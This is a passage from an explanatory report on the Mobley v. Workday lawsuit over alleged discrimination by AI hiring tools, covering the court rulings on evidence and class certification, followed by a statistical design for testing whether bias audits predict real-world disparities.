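A lawsuit against Workday, a supplier of human-resources software, may produce evidence about tools that do read résumés. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He alleges that he applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's tools, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report. Some rejections allegedly came within hours. Workday denies wrongdoing. It says that its tools evaluate qualifications and that its customers control how applicants are sorted and rejected.

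The court dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but let the case proceed on disparate impact. The law firm Duane Morris reports that these claims first covered race, disability and age, and that in November 2025 the plaintiffs asked to add claims about sex.

One of the disputed features is Candidate Skills Match. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes the feature as extracting skills from the job posting and the application, comparing them, and reporting the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". It can also return "pending" or "unable to score". The description does not show whether the feature uses a language model, but the task is much the same as the one language models performed in the name-swap audits.

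The order let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 so that they could join his age claim. The judge treated the recommendation system's effect on older applicants as a question common to all of them, even if employers weighed its recommendations differently. A "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend someone, but the court did not decide whether every score below "strong" would. The tool's impact ratio would depend on which scores count as refusals, just as an impact ratio for numerical scores depends on the cutoff.

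The plaintiffs also alleged that a Workday product connected employers to pymetrics and that its models learned only from current employees. Workday replied that the product was just a bridge to other companies' AI. The pymetrics study does not show whether those models processed any of Mobley's applications.

#### The order on evidence

In May 2026, a magistrate judge refused the plaintiffs' request for Workday's bias-testing data, according to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood. She found that attorney-client privilege protected the data because Workday had represented that its lawyers selected the data, that the tests were for legal advice and not business purposes, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. She also found that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a fact sheet.

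The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because Workday had no legal right to obtain the data on demand. Some customers whom the plaintiffs had subpoenaed said the plaintiffs should get the data from Workday. The judge encouraged the two sides to work the problem out.

The plaintiffs won access to Workday's own filings with federal agencies about its workforce. Workday uses the same tools it sells, so the judge considered the filings relevant to what the company knew about possible disparities. But workforce figures do not include everyone who applied, so they are not enough on their own to calculate a selection rate.

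Maatman and colleagues advise companies to have their lawyers direct bias testing so that it stays privileged. If many follow this advice, outsiders will see fewer of the tests that vendors run before selling a tool. Audits that employers publish under New York's law presumably could not be kept confidential this way.

#### The request for a class action

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action, which would let a few named plaintiffs represent everyone in a defined group. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' current workforces and so reproduces existing biases. Workday disputes this. The plaintiffs also argue that Mobley's degree from Morehouse College could have indicated his race. A name-swap audit that left the college unchanged would not detect the effect of such a signal.

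BIN 1230's account of the request gives totals that the plaintiffs take from a Workday witness, but no selection rates by race, sex or age. Employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, about one for every 13 applications. An applicant with that chance of an offer each time would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. Among millions of applicants, some will have such a record by chance alone, and others because they apply for very competitive jobs. Mobley's record therefore cannot establish a disparity between groups without selection rates for those groups.

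Workday replied with two filings on 10 November. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026), which links to the filings but did not review the plaintiffs' motion, reports the company's main arguments:

- The proposed classes would include millions of applicants to thousands of job openings at hundreds of employers over six years.
- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them.
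- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation.
- More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but for most of them there is no evidence that the AI scored them at all.

These are Workday's claims, and the court has not ruled on them. Under the 2025 order, a plaintiff alleging disparate impact by age must prove a significant disparity, a specific practice, and a causal link between the two. If Workday's claim about the expert is accurate, the expert's report contains no ages and could not establish a significant disparity by age. The report might still support the race or sex claims, but Workday's description omits what the expert found on those.

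Workday also argues that the plaintiffs' own statements describe the same rejections and silence whether or not an employer had enabled a disputed feature (112 had and nearly 500 had not). This comparison reveals little, because most applications fail anyway. A better test would compare impact ratios between employers with and without the feature, or at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on. Either test would require applicant data that the plaintiffs have struggled to get.

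Workday and the plaintiffs disagree partly about whether to pool applicants across employers and jobs. Workday wants the court to judge the tools employer by employer and job by job, which fits the way Bommasani and colleagues measured adverse impact. But few jobs have enough applicants for a significance test, so this approach could make a real disparity hard to prove. The plaintiffs' broader groups would give more precise results, but a simple pooled ratio could hide disparities or create false ones. Comparing applicants within each job and then combining the comparisons would avoid creating false disparities. Separate results for the largest jobs would show whether the average hides any real ones.

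Judge Rita Lin will hear the class request on 9 March 2027, together with Workday's motion to make the people who joined the age claim sue individually. She must also consider whether the plaintiffs' lawyers can represent a class. Law360 reported in January 2026 that a judge in the case had doubts about this and said evidence indicated the lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel".

### What a test of prediction would need

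Neither the pymetrics nor the Workday example shows whether an audit can predict the disparities a tool will produce. To test this, a researcher would need to measure the name-swap gap and outcome-audit ratio of many tools before employers start using them, then measure the selection rates of real applicants afterward.

Each observation would be one tool as one employer uses it for one job, with a fixed model, prompt and cutoff. A new observation begins if the vendor replaces the model. The outcome audit could run the tool on the employer's past applicants without affecting any decisions. The researcher should register both results before seeing the later ones and include employers whose tools did badly. Otherwise, employers could withdraw tools with low ratios, and the remaining tools would make the audits look better or worse than they are.

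Applicants would have to report their own race and sex. Labels inferred from names would be particularly misleading here, because a tool's reaction to names changes the impact ratio that an auditor calculates from those labels. The name-swap gap could then seem to predict a disparity that came partly from the labelling.

The test would also need many tools, and the name swap would need more than the outcome audit. The race gaps had a standard deviation of about 1.1 percentage points across the fourteen models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. Suppose the true gaps between real Black and White applicants vary between tools with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the name effect is one part of each gap, independent of the rest. Even with perfect measurements, the correlation between the name-swap gap and the full gap would be only 1.1/5, or 0.22, so the name-swap gap would predict little about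 the total disparity.

Sampling error lowers the correlations further:

reliability = variance of the true gaps / (variance of the true gaps + sampling variance)

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

With 400 White and 60 Black applicants and selection rates of 40% and 30%, the sampling variance of the gap is 41 squared percentage points. The variance of the true gaps is 5², or 25, so the reliability is 25/(25 + 41), or 0.38. The table lists how many tools are needed for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. It assumes that the true gaps stay the same between the two periods, both periods have equally many applicants, and the name-swap gap has no sampling error.

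| Applicants per tool in each period | Outcome audit: correlation with later gap | Tools needed | Name swap: correlation with later gap | Tools needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 White, 60 Black | 0.38 | 52 | 0.14 | 425 |
| 4,000 White, 600 Black | 0.86 | 8 | 0.20 | 186 |

Assuming that gaps stay the same favours the outcome audit. The audit's advantage shrinks if employers often change their prompts or if different people apply the next year. Many tools also share an underlying model, so 186 tools built on three models would provide less information than 186 unrelated ones.

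An earlier impact ratio could predict a later one because one group keeps applying with fewer of the required licences, so a good prediction would not show whether the tool discriminates. To evaluate the name-swap audit, the researcher should also repeat the name swap on the later applicants' résumés and check whether the earlier gap predicted the new one. This is a fairer test of what the audit measures, and it does not require waiting for thousands of applicants.

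Several studies have parts of this design. Gaebler and colleagues ran both audits on eleven models, but the school district did not use any of them, so there were no later decisions to predict. Gerchick and colleagues found earlier and later posted reports for some of the same tools, but the reports had no name-swap results and their data sometimes overlapped. Bommasani and colleagues had real outcomes for many positions, but they did not report what pymetrics had measured for each model before deployment, and the name-swap gap was zero by design. Employers therefore cannot use these studies to estimate how well either audit predicts disparities in a language model screener.

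The pymetrics simulation suggests an easier first step. A vendor could run one set of stored applications through many customers' configurations to test whether tools with larger name-swap gaps also have lower impact ratios on the same people. This would not show how those tools perform on later applicants or what recruiters do with the results.

Even that requires a vendor willing to share its data. pymetrics gave Bommasani and colleagues its data under an agreement that let the company remove confidential information but not block publication. They know of no practical way to get similar data from other vendors, and they worry that their findings may discourage companies from sharing. They recommend that legislators consider requiring vendors to give researchers access, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for very large online platforms.
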